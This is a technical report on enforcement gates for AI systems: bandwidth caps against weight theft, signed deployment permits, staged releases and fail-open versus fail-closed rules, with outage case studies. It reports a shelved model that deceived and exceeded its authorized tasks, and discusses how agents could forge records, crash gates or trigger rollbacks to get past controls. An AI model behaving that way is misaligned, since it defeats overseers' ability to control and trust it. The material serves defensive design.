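Limiting outbound bandwidth can protect model weights particularly well. A large model's weights take up so much storage that a cap on the transfer rate makes them slow to copy, which gives the security team more time to notice. In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary controls of this kind for the secure environments that hold its model weights. It presented them as one of several protections against non-state attackers, alongside a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights.

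The time a thief needs to copy a model's weights is the file size divided by the transfer rate. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file (10¹² bytes). If outbound traffic is capped at 10 megabits per second (1.25 million bytes per second), copying the file takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days.

| Outbound rate | Time to copy one terabyte |
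|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

If the security team noticed the transfer after a full day at 10 megabits per second, about 11% of the file would have left. At 10 gigabits per second, the whole file would have left before most teams had read the alert. The lower rate is still enough for ordinary text, since it carries 1.25 million bytes, or roughly 400 pages, each second.

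The cap has to apply to total outbound traffic, because ten machines each allowed 10 megabits per second could together send the file in 22 hours. A thief who compressed the weights to half their size would also halve the time, though this might reduce the model's quality. The company sometimes has to move weights to another data centre, which needs an exception with its own permit.

Bandwidth limits do almost nothing to stop small secrets from leaking. At 10 megabits per second, a 10-megabyte file of customer records leaves in eight seconds, and a password takes far less time. A bandwidth limit also lets traffic through without verifying anything, so it is not a fail-closed gate. The delay it adds helps only if somebody is watching and can cut the connection.

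### What isolation costs

The Decoder describes an earlier OpenAI proposal that AI systems should be able to run offline, isolated from untrusted networks. The obstacles to disconnecting models were largely practical. An OpenAI security engineer, whose anonymous post appears in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), pointed out that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments. Each change can open a route that somebody then has to find and close. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the engineer still thought the problem could be solved.

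In an October interview with Fortune, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler raised a broader objection to air gaps, which physically separate a data centre from the internet. Researchers could no longer work on the machines remotely, so teams would have to move to the data centres. Adler doubted that the gain in security would justify such a large burden, especially for a company whose competitors did not take it on.

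Since October, OpenAI has trained frontier models without live internet access, which shows that frontier training does not depend on it. The company did not have to station its researchers in data centres to do this.

OpenAI did not build an air gap, so its work does not change Adler's estimate of what one would cost. Its researchers and support services kept their connections, which made the change affordable but left the weaknesses that its testing agents found. Those weaknesses are relevant to Adler's doubt about the benefits of an air gap, because one would have removed those routes to the internet. The value of removing them depends on how well the remaining gates work after the repairs, which OpenAI's published tests cannot settle for models stronger than those that ran the tests.

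Even the cheaper version was expensive and slowed research. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, without giving a figure, and the September pause took almost another two weeks. It is unclear how well a model that learned to browse in a saved copy of the web will handle live sites, which change, fail and respond to visitors' actions. If such models are noticeably worse, a developer that stays offline will be at a disadvantage to one that does not. Anthropic's restrictions ease that competitive pressure only slightly, because they apply to evaluations. Neither company has promised to keep its limits in place for any fixed period.

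## Observed practice: gates on deployment and configuration changes

Keeping the fine-tuning job offline protects customer records only until the new support model goes live, because the model's answers may repeat what it learned. The gate on deployment changes is the last protection. Google and other companies already run such gates on ordinary software. An AI service needs them in more places because people can change how it behaves without changing its code.

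### Seven kinds of change

| Change | Example at the refund company | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A new release of the program that passes questions to the model | One customer receives another's conversation |
| Model weights | The retrained model replaces version 17 | The model repeats addresses from its training data |
| System prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) | A new sentence about refund deadlines | A wrong deadline reaches every customer at once |
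| Tool list | The model gains a tool that pays refunds | A model that could only give bad advice can now lose money |
| Permissions | The limit for each refund rises from $50 to $5,000 | One mistake costs up to a hundred times as much |
| Safety-filter settings | The filter for personal data becomes less sensitive | Addresses that the filter used to catch get through |
| The gate's own policy | Changes by agents no longer need a second approver | Every later change loses a check |

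A team may test each new build for a day but approve an edit to a settings file in a minute. If that edit adds two digits to the refund limit, it could cost more than a badly trained model. The gate should therefore cover settings as well as builds, even if small edits need fewer tests.

Changes to the gate's own policy need the most care. The gate has to check them under the old policy. Otherwise, a change that removes the need for a second approver could pass without one. Kubernetes does not send outside gates the changes to their own settings, so the company needs a separate control there, such as a rule that two administrators make the change together.

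### One build and one environment

Suppose a manager approves "the new refund model" on Monday. On Tuesday the agent retrains the model with extra examples and saves the result under the same name. A gate that compares names would release Tuesday's model on Monday's approval. The permit should instead contain the hash of the exact file or package the manager approved for deployment. Tuesday's model has a different hash, so the gate cannot release it under Monday's permit.

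*Kube Policies BinauthZ*, an engineering account from the payments company Block, explains that the cluster software Kubernetes will by default fetch and run the program at a given address even if someone has swapped it since the review. Block extended its admission gate to verify signatures and attestations (signed statements about how a program was built or what checks it passed) before the program enters the cluster.

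The permit also has to name the target environment. In the company's test environment, the customers are invented and the refund tool moves no money, so an engineer might reasonably approve a model there that nobody has checked for leaked addresses. The model would have the same hash in production, so the hash alone can't distinguish the two approvals. The audience field distinguishes them if each environment has its own gate, but if one gate serves both, the action digest has to include the environment.

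### From training run to production

The fine-tuning job has now produced version 18 of the support model. A release gate could handle it in six steps:

1. **Build record.** The training service signs a record with the hash of the new weights and the hashes of the starting model, the code and the data. The agent does not have the service's key, so it cannot write this record itself. The decision point can compare the record with the permit that started the job, which listed the same inputs.
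2. **Evaluation results.** A separate test service fetches the weights by their hash and asks the model several hundred questions about refunds. It also checks that answers on other subjects have not become worse, and tries to draw customers' details out of the model. It signs the scores together with the hash.
3. **Approval.** Someone other than the author reads the scores and approves this hash for production.
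4. **Permit.** The decision point confirms that the build record, the scores and the approval all name the same hash and satisfy its rules. The issuer then signs a permit with the hash, the environment, the version to replace and an expiry time.
5. **Check in production.** The gate hashes the file that production is about to load and compares it with the permit. If they match and version 17 is still running, the gate makes the switch.
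6. **Later check.** A monitor regularly hashes the model in service and compares it with the approved version. This would reveal that an administrator had copied a different file onto the machine after the switch.

Companies often compress a model before they deploy it, storing its numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Compression changes the file's hash and sometimes the model's answers, so the test service has to test the compressed file. If it tests the original, the gate will either block the release or need an exception that lets an untested file through.

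When an agent writes the change for the refund task, a second engineer should approve it, because the engineer who assigned the task wants it finished. A second agent is a weaker substitute, particularly if it runs on the same model and is likely to make the same mistakes.

### Binary Authorization, SLSA and in-toto

Google runs its services on a cluster system called Borg and controls deployments with an enforcement check called Binary Authorization. According to Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, the check ensures that production software is reviewed and approved before deployment, and it applies to every service on Borg. Google designed it to guard against insiders, who, like many AI agents, already have working credentials. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) write that Google still uses it to verify where its code came from.

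Google also sells Binary Authorization to companies that deploy containers (packages holding a program and the software it depends on). Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* explains that if a system controls only who may deploy, a developer might still put a test build into production by accident, or skip the tests in a hurry.

According to Google Cloud's *Key concepts*, a signer creates an attestation by signing the digest of a container image (the stored form of a container), and the product's enforcer verifies the signature before deploying the image. Google Cloud's *Secure deployments* lists three things an attestation can show: that a particular system built the image, that the image complies with a policy on known vulnerabilities, or that it is ready to move from development to quality assurance.

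An attestation records that an image has completed a step, and the rules at the destination determine whether that is enough to admit the image. If test and production accept the same signer for the same step, an image approved for one can enter the other. The company can avoid this by using a different signer for each environment. It also has to check each rule's setting. A rule can require attestations, block every image or allow every image, so an installed gate may be letting everything through unchecked.

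For the later check, Google Cloud offers continuous validation, a preview feature that periodically compares running images with a policy. It only logs images that do not comply, so it is not a gate.

Two open projects supply the records that such a gate can check. An in-toto attestation identifies an artefact by its hash and makes a claim about it, such as how a service built it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which incorporates key concepts from Google's internal check, grades how trustworthy a build record is. Build level 1 only requires the record to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the build steps. Level 3 matters for the refund task because the agent may have written the training code, which could use the signing key to forge its build record if it had access to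 it.

These tools work better for programs than for models. If the support service's container fetches its weights and system prompt when it starts, someone can replace both without changing the image's digest, and Binary Authorization will still allow the image. The company could put the weights and prompt inside the image, or have the approved program load only weights and prompts whose hashes are on a signed list.

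### Allow, quarantine or block

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a "promotion gate" for models that checks model weights, datasets, software packages and containers before they enter a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. They argue that developers rarely use cryptography to bind claims about a model to the model, so different teams enforce those claims inconsistently.

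An artefact should arrive with two sets of claims. Training claims cover how someone made it, including the data, code, software environment, training settings and hardware. Release claims cover how to use it safely: its file format, any code it contains, the results of scans and tests, and the access it needs to networks, files and processors. Other gates could also use the access list. For example, if the claims for the support model list no outside connections, the company's egress gate can block any outbound connection from it.

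The gate checks an artefact's format, scans its contents and verifies any signatures and build records. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the artefact and records why. In the one case that Tan and colleagues describe step by step, a team downloads a model from a public site. The model is unsigned, and its file format can run code during loading. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing and how to fix it, such as by converting the file to a safer format. If the team has suitable monitoring tools, it may also load the model in a sandbox. The gate would then block the model if unexpected programs or outbound connections appeared.

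Quarantine still fails closed, since the artefact stays out. It separates missing evidence from signs of an attack, so staff know whether to ask the supplier for a signature or call the security team. It also creates a queue for people to clear, which will tempt them to grant exceptions if it grows long. Because the gate verifies signatures only "when present", the company's policy has to make some of them compulsory. Otherwise an unsigned model could fare better than one with a bad signature.

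*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a four-page position paper with an evaluation plan but no results. Tan and colleagues intend to test the gate on compromised packages, malicious models from a public site, and models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a rare input. They would measure delay, false alarms on harmless artefacts and how often staff make exceptions. They would also measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. The gate can still allow a model after a rule fires, so the final decisions, which they also plan to record, will be more informative. They accept that scanning cannot fully detect backdoors, and a model with a backdoor could have a complete set of genuine signatures.

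### A fingerprint of the approved configuration

A release gate stops a change from taking effect. Another approach lets the altered system run but removes its authority to act. Erik P, an individual practitioner, proposes this in *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. He notes that the Board, in its report, considers it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time at scale. He concludes that each action has to be checked, and includes a design that he sent to NIST in January 2026.

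In this design, the agent's credential contains a fingerprint of its approved configuration, covering the model, the scaffold (the software around the model), the list of tools and the deployment settings. Before a high-impact action such as a wire transfer, the gate compares this fingerprint with that of the running system. Any difference voids the credential. If an engineer bypasses the release gate by editing the support model's settings directly to add the refund tool, the model's next attempt to pay a refund fails because its fingerprint has changed.

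The comparison is reliable only if the running fingerprint is measured by something the agent does not control, such as the machine's hardware or the service that loads the model. In the sequence that Erik P describes, the configuration hash arrives with the agent's request, so an altered agent could send the old hash. A company that rents a model from another developer may be able to record only the model's name, in which case the developer could change the weights without altering the fingerprint.

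Voiding the credential after any drift is also disruptive, since even correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would stop the agent until someone approved the new configuration. If an agent keeps notes between conversations, those notes change constantly, so the fingerprint would have to exclude them even though they can affect what the agent does. The company could reduce the disruption by calculating the new fingerprint during the release process and issuing a new credential when the change goes live. Erik P lists tests for the design, including one in which a changed configuration should lead to a denial, but reports no results.

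### Releasing a model in stages

Developers of frontier models also divide a release into stages, so that a model gains access gradually. OpenAI describes three stages in its November 2026 account. The company trains and tests a model in sandboxes during research, has employees use it for practical work during internal deployment, and makes it available to people and organisations more broadly in external deployment. The safety review before a model moves to the next stage covers the safeguards as well as the model.

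During research, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. After that, it relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the account, reports that a model in internal deployment may have access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools.

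The review before internal deployment may matter as much as the one before public release, because a model with access to code and infrastructure can cause side effects long before any customer uses it. Moving a model from research to internal use changes its tool list and permissions, even if its weights stay the same, so an approval for research should not carry over to internal use.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, if the risk that remains after safeguards is unacceptable, the company does not deploy the model until further measures make the risk acceptable. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records its reasoning, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. A gate could check some of those conditions. For example, if the reasoning assumes that a model cannot make payments, the permit could be valid only for a tool list without a payment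 tool.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work to users.

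This is good evidence that a review can stop a commercially important release at a late stage, since the model was due to go into ChatGPT and Codex. But managers made the decision, and it depended on people following it. Unless the software also blocked the release, an employee who misunderstood the decision, or an agent with access to the release system, could still deploy the model.

A fail-closed release gate would enforce the decision without anyone having to write a ban. No issuer would have signed a permit to deploy those weights in the public environment, so the gate would block them. But people would still have to make the decision. A program can compare a score with a threshold, but somebody has to choose the tests, set the threshold and judge whether a model that behaves well in most of the tests is honest enough for millions of users.

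The decision also differs from a permit in that managers decided about a named model, GPT-6.1 Astra, while a permit covers one set of weights. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. It plans to find the cause of the problems and use further training to reward the right behaviour. Each retrained version will have a new hash, so a ban on the old hash would not cover it. A gate that requires positive approval would hold every version until it had passed its own tests.

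### Returning to the last approved version

Suppose version 18 of the support model goes live at 14:00, and by 14:20 it is promising refunds the company does not owe. Version 17 gave customers an outdated policy but did less damage. An engineer wants to restore version 17 immediately. The gate must treat the rollback either as a new change or as one the company has already approved.

The argument for not requiring a new permit is speed. Version 17 passed its tests and ran in production until 20 minutes ago, so a new review is unlikely to reveal much, and every minute of delay allows more false promises. A slow permit process also encourages people to bypass the gate, as Meiklejohn did when his app failed during a concert.

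Rolling back to a previously approved version can be unsafe. If version 18 closed a security hole, restoring version 17 reopens it, and an attacker or agent that can trigger rollbacks can do this on purpose. The risk is greater if the gate accepts any version that was ever approved, because the requester can then choose a version for its flaws. The rest of the system may also have changed. Version 17 may not be able to read records that version 18 wrote in a new format, and if someone updated the system prompt at the same time as the weights, restoring only the weights creates a combination that nobody has tested.

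Requiring a new permit deals with much of this, since the decision point can check for withdrawn versions and changed rules. But the company then depends on the decision point and the issuer during an emergency that may also have disabled them. If the faulty change was to the gate's own policy, the gate might block the rollback that would fix it.

A company can avoid most of the delay by signing the return permit in advance. When the issuer approves version 18, it also signs a permit to restore version 17 with its prompt, tools and settings. This permit works once, only in production and only while version 18 is running, and it expires after perhaps a week. The gate keeps a copy, so the engineer can use it even if the issuer is down. Revocation matters more for this permit than for the five-minute one because it lasts much longer. If someone finds a serious fault in version 17 on the second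 day, the company has to withdraw the permit from the gate's store.

This seems the best default for code and weights, but not for every kind of change. If the morning's change cut the refund limit from $5,000 to $50, undoing it would let the model issue larger refunds, so it should need a new permit even though the higher limit was approved before. A rollback that only removes tools or lowers limits could go through without one.

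An urgent fix is harder to handle because nobody has approved it before. For emergencies, Google Cloud's product has a logged "breakglass" option that admits images that violate the policy. A company can make such exceptions rarer by adding a faster route through the same gate. The fix would still need a build record, a second person's approval and a permit for its exact hash, but only a short set of tests at first. The permit could be a 24-hour lease, during which the team runs the remaining tests.

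The team also has to decide in advance what happens if the lease expires, because rolling back the urgent fix would restore the original fault. For the support model, the safest fallback may be to send refund questions to staff instead of letting the model answer them.

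## When a gate cannot verify: failure rules and the record of outages

A gate depends on other services for its keys, rules, record of used permits and the current time. Eventually an action will arrive while one of these services is unavailable. A fail-closed gate will not let that action take effect, but its designer still has to decide whether the request should wait or end, who should be notified, and what should happen to a job that has already run for a week.

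### Nine causes and six responses

The gate can deny a request, which ends it, or hold it until the missing service returns. It can quarantine the request, setting it aside for inspection, or escalate it to a person. If the work is already under way, the gate can let it run on its unexpired lease or continue with reduced powers, for example without tools or a network connection.

The table gives a starting point for each cause. These are judgements, and a company may have good reasons to depart from them.

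| What has gone wrong | New action | Work already under way | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer is unreachable | Hold, unless the agent already has a valid permit | Run on the unexpired lease | The gate can verify existing permits, but nobody can get a new one. |
| Revocation data is stale | Hold, unless the action is easy to undo | Run on the unexpired lease | A withdrawn permit looks the same as a good one. |
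| The gate does not know the signing key | Quarantine and fetch the key list again; deny if the key is still unknown | Run on the unexpired lease | The cause may be a routine key change or a forgery. |
| The gate's clock has drifted | Deny and escalate | Run on the lease, timed by a counter that ignores the date | The gate cannot tell whether a permit has expired. |
| The policy is missing or blank | Deny and escalate | Continue with reduced powers | No rule allows the action. |
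| Attestation fails | Quarantine and escalate | Cut off credentials and network, then stop the work | The software or machine may not be the approved one. |
| The nonce store is down | Hold | Run on the unexpired lease | The gate cannot tell a first use from a copy. |
| The audit log does not accept entries | Hold, or use a small local log for actions that are easy to undo | Continue with reduced powers, without irreversible actions | An effect would leave no record. |
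| The gate has crashed | Deny, by keeping the route shut | Run on the lease if another component enforces it; otherwise suspend | Nothing is checking new requests. |

A five-minute permit expires during a long hold, as it does in a long queue, so the agent needs a new one when the missing service returns. This is useful because the decision point then re-evaluates the request under current conditions.

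Switching to a second nonce store can defeat the check. *ZeroGate* points out that two independent regional databases can each accept the same copied pass. The second store is safe only if it has every nonce the first recorded.

### Suspending a run and refusing a new one

Refusing a new job delays it, but its code and data are still there when the gate recovers. Abruptly stopping a running job loses the work done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights and everything else needed to resume. If a run on 10,000 accelerators saves a checkpoint every hour, an abrupt stop can waste up to 10,000 accelerator-hours. Saving a checkpoint before stopping might take five minutes, or about 830 accelerator-hours.

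A job cannot save its work during an orderly suspension if its storage credential expires at the same moment as its lease. The company can set a warning before the lease expires and let a narrower permission, to write one checkpoint to one place, last a few minutes longer. If the model is using tools, the gate should withdraw access to them before the save begins.

The right response also depends on why the check failed. An unreachable issuer is not evidence against the job, so there is time to save its work. A failed attestation or a deliberate withdrawal of permission may mean that the job itself is dangerous, and then losing an hour's work is the lesser harm. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts, by contrast, the activity continues while people decide.

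Resuming a suspended run should require a new permit, because the rules may have changed in the meantime. Other users cannot use the run's accelerators while it is suspended unless the company releases them, which creates pressure to resume quickly.

### How often a gate will block

Suppose a gate needs three services for every decision, and each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are available for

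0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

of the time, or 99.7%. The remaining 0.3% comes to about 26 hours a year (0.002997 × 8,760 hours). A company that starts 40 jobs a day, spread evenly, would have to hold about 44 of them each year. If the three services always failed together, the gate would block for only about 9 hours, because the outages would overlap.

The company can reduce this blocking by removing dependencies. For example, a gate that keeps the issuer's public key does not have to contact the issuer for each check. The company can also run two copies of each service. If the copies failed independently, the blocking would fall to about a minute and a half a year. But copies usually share software and settings, and a fault in either of these can stop both copies at once.

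Leases protect running work differently. If a job renews a 60-minute lease every 30 minutes, it will have between 30 and 60 minutes left when the issuer fails, depending on how recently it renewed. The job is therefore sure to survive an outage of up to 30 minutes. But if an engineer withdraws permission just after a renewal, the job may continue for up to 60 minutes.

| Lease, renewed at half-life | Outage it is sure to survive | Longest delay before a withdrawal takes effect |
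|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours |

Renewing earlier lengthens the outage a lease can survive (the middle column) without changing the last column. A 60-minute lease renewed every 20 minutes survives at least 40 minutes of outage, but needs 50% more renewals than one renewed every 30 minutes. The gate can also end a job as soon as the issuer explicitly refuses a renewal, which cuts the usual delay in stopping the job to 30 minutes when leases are renewed at half-life. If the issuer is unreachable, it can't send a refusal, so the 60-minute limit still applies.

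*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates why a job cannot enforce its own lease. In the example, a worker program loses its authority to a second worker but is not notified. It keeps running as if it still held the lease, and only a check at the system it is trying to change stops the outdated action.

### Clusters that could not repair themselves

Kubernetes administrators choose between failing open and failing closed with a single setting. It applies when the API server sends a request to an outside service, called a webhook, for an admission check. If the webhook does not answer, a setting of "Fail" rejects the request and "Ignore" lets it through. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* gives "Fail" as the default.

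The security argument for that default is that an attacker could otherwise bypass the check by disabling the webhook. Kubernetes (2022) makes this argument in a blog post, but warns that failing closed can disrupt the cluster and suggests that critical controls fail closed and lesser ones fail open. The project currently advises letting webhooks that modify requests fail open and having a separate check validate the final result, so that an outage of the modifying webhook doesn't block requests that already comply.

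The worst disruptions are circular. A webhook usually runs as a program inside the cluster it protects. If its machine fails, the cluster has to start the program on another machine, and the request to do so may need the webhook's approval. Two webhooks that check each other's programs can get stuck the same way if both are down at once.

*Kyverno killed my API Server. Again* (zwindler, 2026) describes such a circular dependency, which an engineer's team hit in February 2026 while upgrading a test cluster. The cluster used Kyverno, a policy webhook, set to fail closed. When the new version of the API server started, it tried to create an object describing the cluster's internal network addresses. The team's settings sent that object to Kyverno for approval. But the server could reach Kyverno only over the internal network, which could not start until the object existed, so the server kept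 crashing.

The team normally fixed Kyverno failures by logging in with an emergency account and deleting the webhook's registration. This time they couldn't log in because the API server wasn't working. A colleague used a separate emergency route into the machine's operating system and turned off all validating webhooks at startup. The server then created its object, and the network and Kyverno started, so the team could turn the checks back on. To prevent a repeat, they exempted two kinds of network object from Kyverno's rules.

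A similar failure did more damage at a development cluster shared by many teams. According to Venafi, a policy webhook had stopped responding, so one of the cluster's control machines couldn't complete an upgrade. Other machines could then report their health only intermittently. Google's automatic repair system treated them as broken and kept destroying and recreating them, which interrupted service for every team. The engineers stopped this by deleting the webhook. Afterwards they limited its checks to the two kinds of object their policy covered and added a probe that restarts it when it hangs.

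A failing gate can also block attempts to repair it. SysEleven, which runs Kubernetes for customers, has seen failing webhook calls congest the API server until unrelated requests timed out, including the one that would have fixed the problem.

These accounts come from people who chose to publish them, so they cannot show how many clusters have such failures. They establish that a fail-closed gate must exempt whatever it needs in order to start, but each exemption is also a route past the gate. At the refund company, the gate's own programs and the network components could run without permit checks in a separate part of the cluster, but only if no agent has a role that can start anything there.

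### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud's outage began in Service Control, a component much like a decision point. It checks that each request to Google's services is authorized and complies with policies and quotas. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the cause was code that Google had released two weeks earlier for an additional quota check. The code could not handle blank fields, but the gradual release had not revealed this because no policy had used the code yet.

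At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a new policy with blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control read it in every region, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Customers' requests failed because the component that had to approve them was not running.

Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40. According to Google's preliminary account, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, bypassing the check allowed most regions to recover. In some larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Recovery in one of them took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Gates that use leases can cause the same rush if thousands of jobs retry their renewals together, so jobs should wait a random and increasing time between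 attempts.

BTW Media reports that, according to Google, the primary failure did not directly affect existing infrastructure resources. Machines already running did not need a new decision, much as a job with an unexpired lease does not need one.

Google decided to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when a check fails. It also promised to spread policy changes gradually. The decision is strong evidence that an experienced operator considered blocking requests too harmful for a quota check. If such a check fails open for an hour, some customers use more than their allowance, and Google can deal with that later. Authorization is different because letting a stranger into a customer's data is hard to reverse. Google did not specify whether authorization checks would also fail open.

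### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had an outage that involved three kinds of failure in one morning. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to a database's permissions put duplicate entries into a file for its Bot Management system, which estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program. The software normally used about 60 traits per request and could accept 200, but the new file exceeded that limit.

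The newer version of Cloudflare's proxy crashed on reading the file and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked likely bots also blocked many real visitors. The rules treated a missing score as a real score of zero. If zero meant "no risk" in a permit gate, the same error could allow actions the gate should block, so the gate should record a missing answer as missing rather than as a number.

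Access, Cloudflare's login gate for companies' internal applications, failed closed. Most login attempts failed from the start of the incident until 13:05, and none of the affected users reached the application they wanted. Existing sessions kept working. Engineers restored logins by switching Access to the older proxy. Most traffic had recovered by 14:30, after they replaced the bad file with an earlier one.

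A 60-minute lease was not certain to outlast either outage. Logins to Access failed for about 97 minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic, so a lease renewed halfway through its term would have needed to last about three and a quarter hours to be certain of outlasting the outage. For Google's slowest region, the lease would have needed to last over five hours. A company that wants withdrawals to take effect within an hour has to accept that some outages will suspend its jobs.

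Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the company had finished the resulting repairs. Most configuration changes now spread in stages and reverse automatically if problems appear. When a component cannot read its new configuration, it uses the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no earlier version is available, the component fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Bot Management now fails open in that case.

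A bot classifier can safely fall back on old settings because they change little in an hour. Old settings are riskier for permissions, because yesterday's policy may still grant access that an engineer withdrew this morning. They also become less suitable as conditions change. On 18 July 2025, part of Google's network lost contact with its controller and failed open. According to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of Google's report, engineers saw no effect on customers at 07:39. At 07:50 the layout of the network changed, and traffic took poor routes, which caused congestion and lost data. A gate that falls back on an old policy should therefore give it an expiry time.

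### Browsers and revoked certificates

Web browsers have a longer record of failing open. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that ties the site's name to a public key. If someone steals the matching private key, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it. For years, browsers checked with the authority whether a certificate was still valid, and accepted it if no answer came.

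Browser makers had practical reasons for not requiring an answer. Hotel networks often block outside connections until a guest logs in, and the login page may use a certificate that the browser has to check. If the browser had required an answer, the guest could not have used the page. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post by an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, adds that requiring an answer would have made the certificate authorities' servers a target, since an attacker could take down many websites by taking down one server.

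An attacker who can use a stolen certificate against a victim can usually also intercept the victim's connections, and so block the revocation check. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares the check to a "seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The check also slowed browsing, by a median of about 300 milliseconds, and revealed to certificate authorities which sites people visited. Chrome planned to drop most of these checks and have Google send browsers a list of important revocations instead. An attacker would have to block that list continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one check.

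When an attacker can cause a check to fail, the failures are not random and fall on exactly the requests that matter. In *Certificate lifetimes*, Markham (2017) quotes Kirk Hall's argument that the old check still greatly improves security if it fails 10% of the time but warns users in the other 90%. That would be right if failures were random. ImperialViolet accepts this kind of reasoning for signed programs that arrive by email, since the sender usually cannot interfere with the recipient's check.

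The industry has since moved towards certificates that expire quickly. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, made 160-hour certificates generally available in January 2026. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, gives unreliable revocation as a reason. With these certificates, a stolen key is useful for less than a week, whereas previously it might have worked for up to 90 days. According to ISRG's announcement of the format, *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*, the certificates would not include an address for checking revocation.

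Most sites have not switched to the short certificates, which Let's Encrypt keeps optional. Its default lifetime is still 90 days. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the maximum will fall to 45 days by February 2028, before an industry limit of 47 days takes effect in March 2029.

Short-lived certificates move the dependency on the issuer from the browser to the website. The browser can reject an expired certificate without contacting anyone, but the website must renew in time. Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs* reports that Certbot, a common renewal program, renews certificates with lifetimes under 10 days when half that time has passed. A 160-hour certificate therefore has 80 hours left at renewal, which gives the website time to get through an outage at the issuer. The same arithmetic applies to the 60-minute lease, though 160 hours would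 be far too long for an agent that has begun to do harm.

### When to fail open

The main argument for failing open is that the gate would have approved most requests that arrive during an outage, so blocking them all does certain harm to prevent a possible harm. A gate that fails closed also becomes a single point of failure and an attractive target for anyone who wants to stop the company's work. People who are blocked repeatedly will look for ways around the gate, or remove it. Google and Cloudflare both chose to fail open in particular parts of their systems after expensive outages.

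The case for failing closed rests on unusual requests. Someone may cause an outage in order to get past the gate, as the browsers' experience shows, and some effects cannot be undone when the gate returns. Agents can also usually wait. Cloudflare's failures kept visitors from websites they needed at that moment, but a fine-tuning job that starts two hours late seldom hurts anyone. The operators' experience is therefore weaker evidence for failing open when the requester is an agent.

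The disagreement depends on a few quantities. Let *q* be the chance that an action arriving during the failure is one the gate should have stopped, *H* the harm if that action takes effect, including the cost of undoing it, and *D* the harm of delaying a request. Blocking is better when

*q* × *H* > *D*

In a hypothetical example, an egress gate rightly refuses one request in 1,000. If a wrongful request could leak a customer file at a cost of $200,000, letting requests through carries an expected harm of $200 each. A delay costs only $15, so the gate should block requests when it cannot verify them. If a wrongful request could do at most $500 of easily repaired damage, the expected harm is 50 cents per request, and failing open is cheaper.

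That second answer changes if the agent can cause the failure. An agent that can crash the gate may then send the very request the gate would refuse, so *q* could approach 1 and the expected harm could approach $500. In that case, the same low-risk action should wait. When an effect can't be undone, it is often impossible to estimate *H* credibly, and blocking is the sounder default.

The rule that follows is to fail closed if an effect is irreversible or could be severe, or if the requester can influence the failure. An action may fail open if it is cheap to undo, has a fixed limit on its size and leaves a record. An action that only reduces an agent's powers, such as stopping a job or withdrawing a tool, should have a route that does not depend on the failed services. For the three gates in the refund example, the rule gives these defaults:

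| Gate | New action | What already exists | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute admission | Hold the job | Run on the unexpired lease, then save and suspend | Stopping any job |
| Egress | Deny requests from jobs with sensitive data; hold routine messages in a queue | Close connections when their permits expire | Alerts to the security team, over a fixed route |
| Deployment | Hold the change | Keep the approved version in service | The return permit signed in advance; removing tools and lowering limits |

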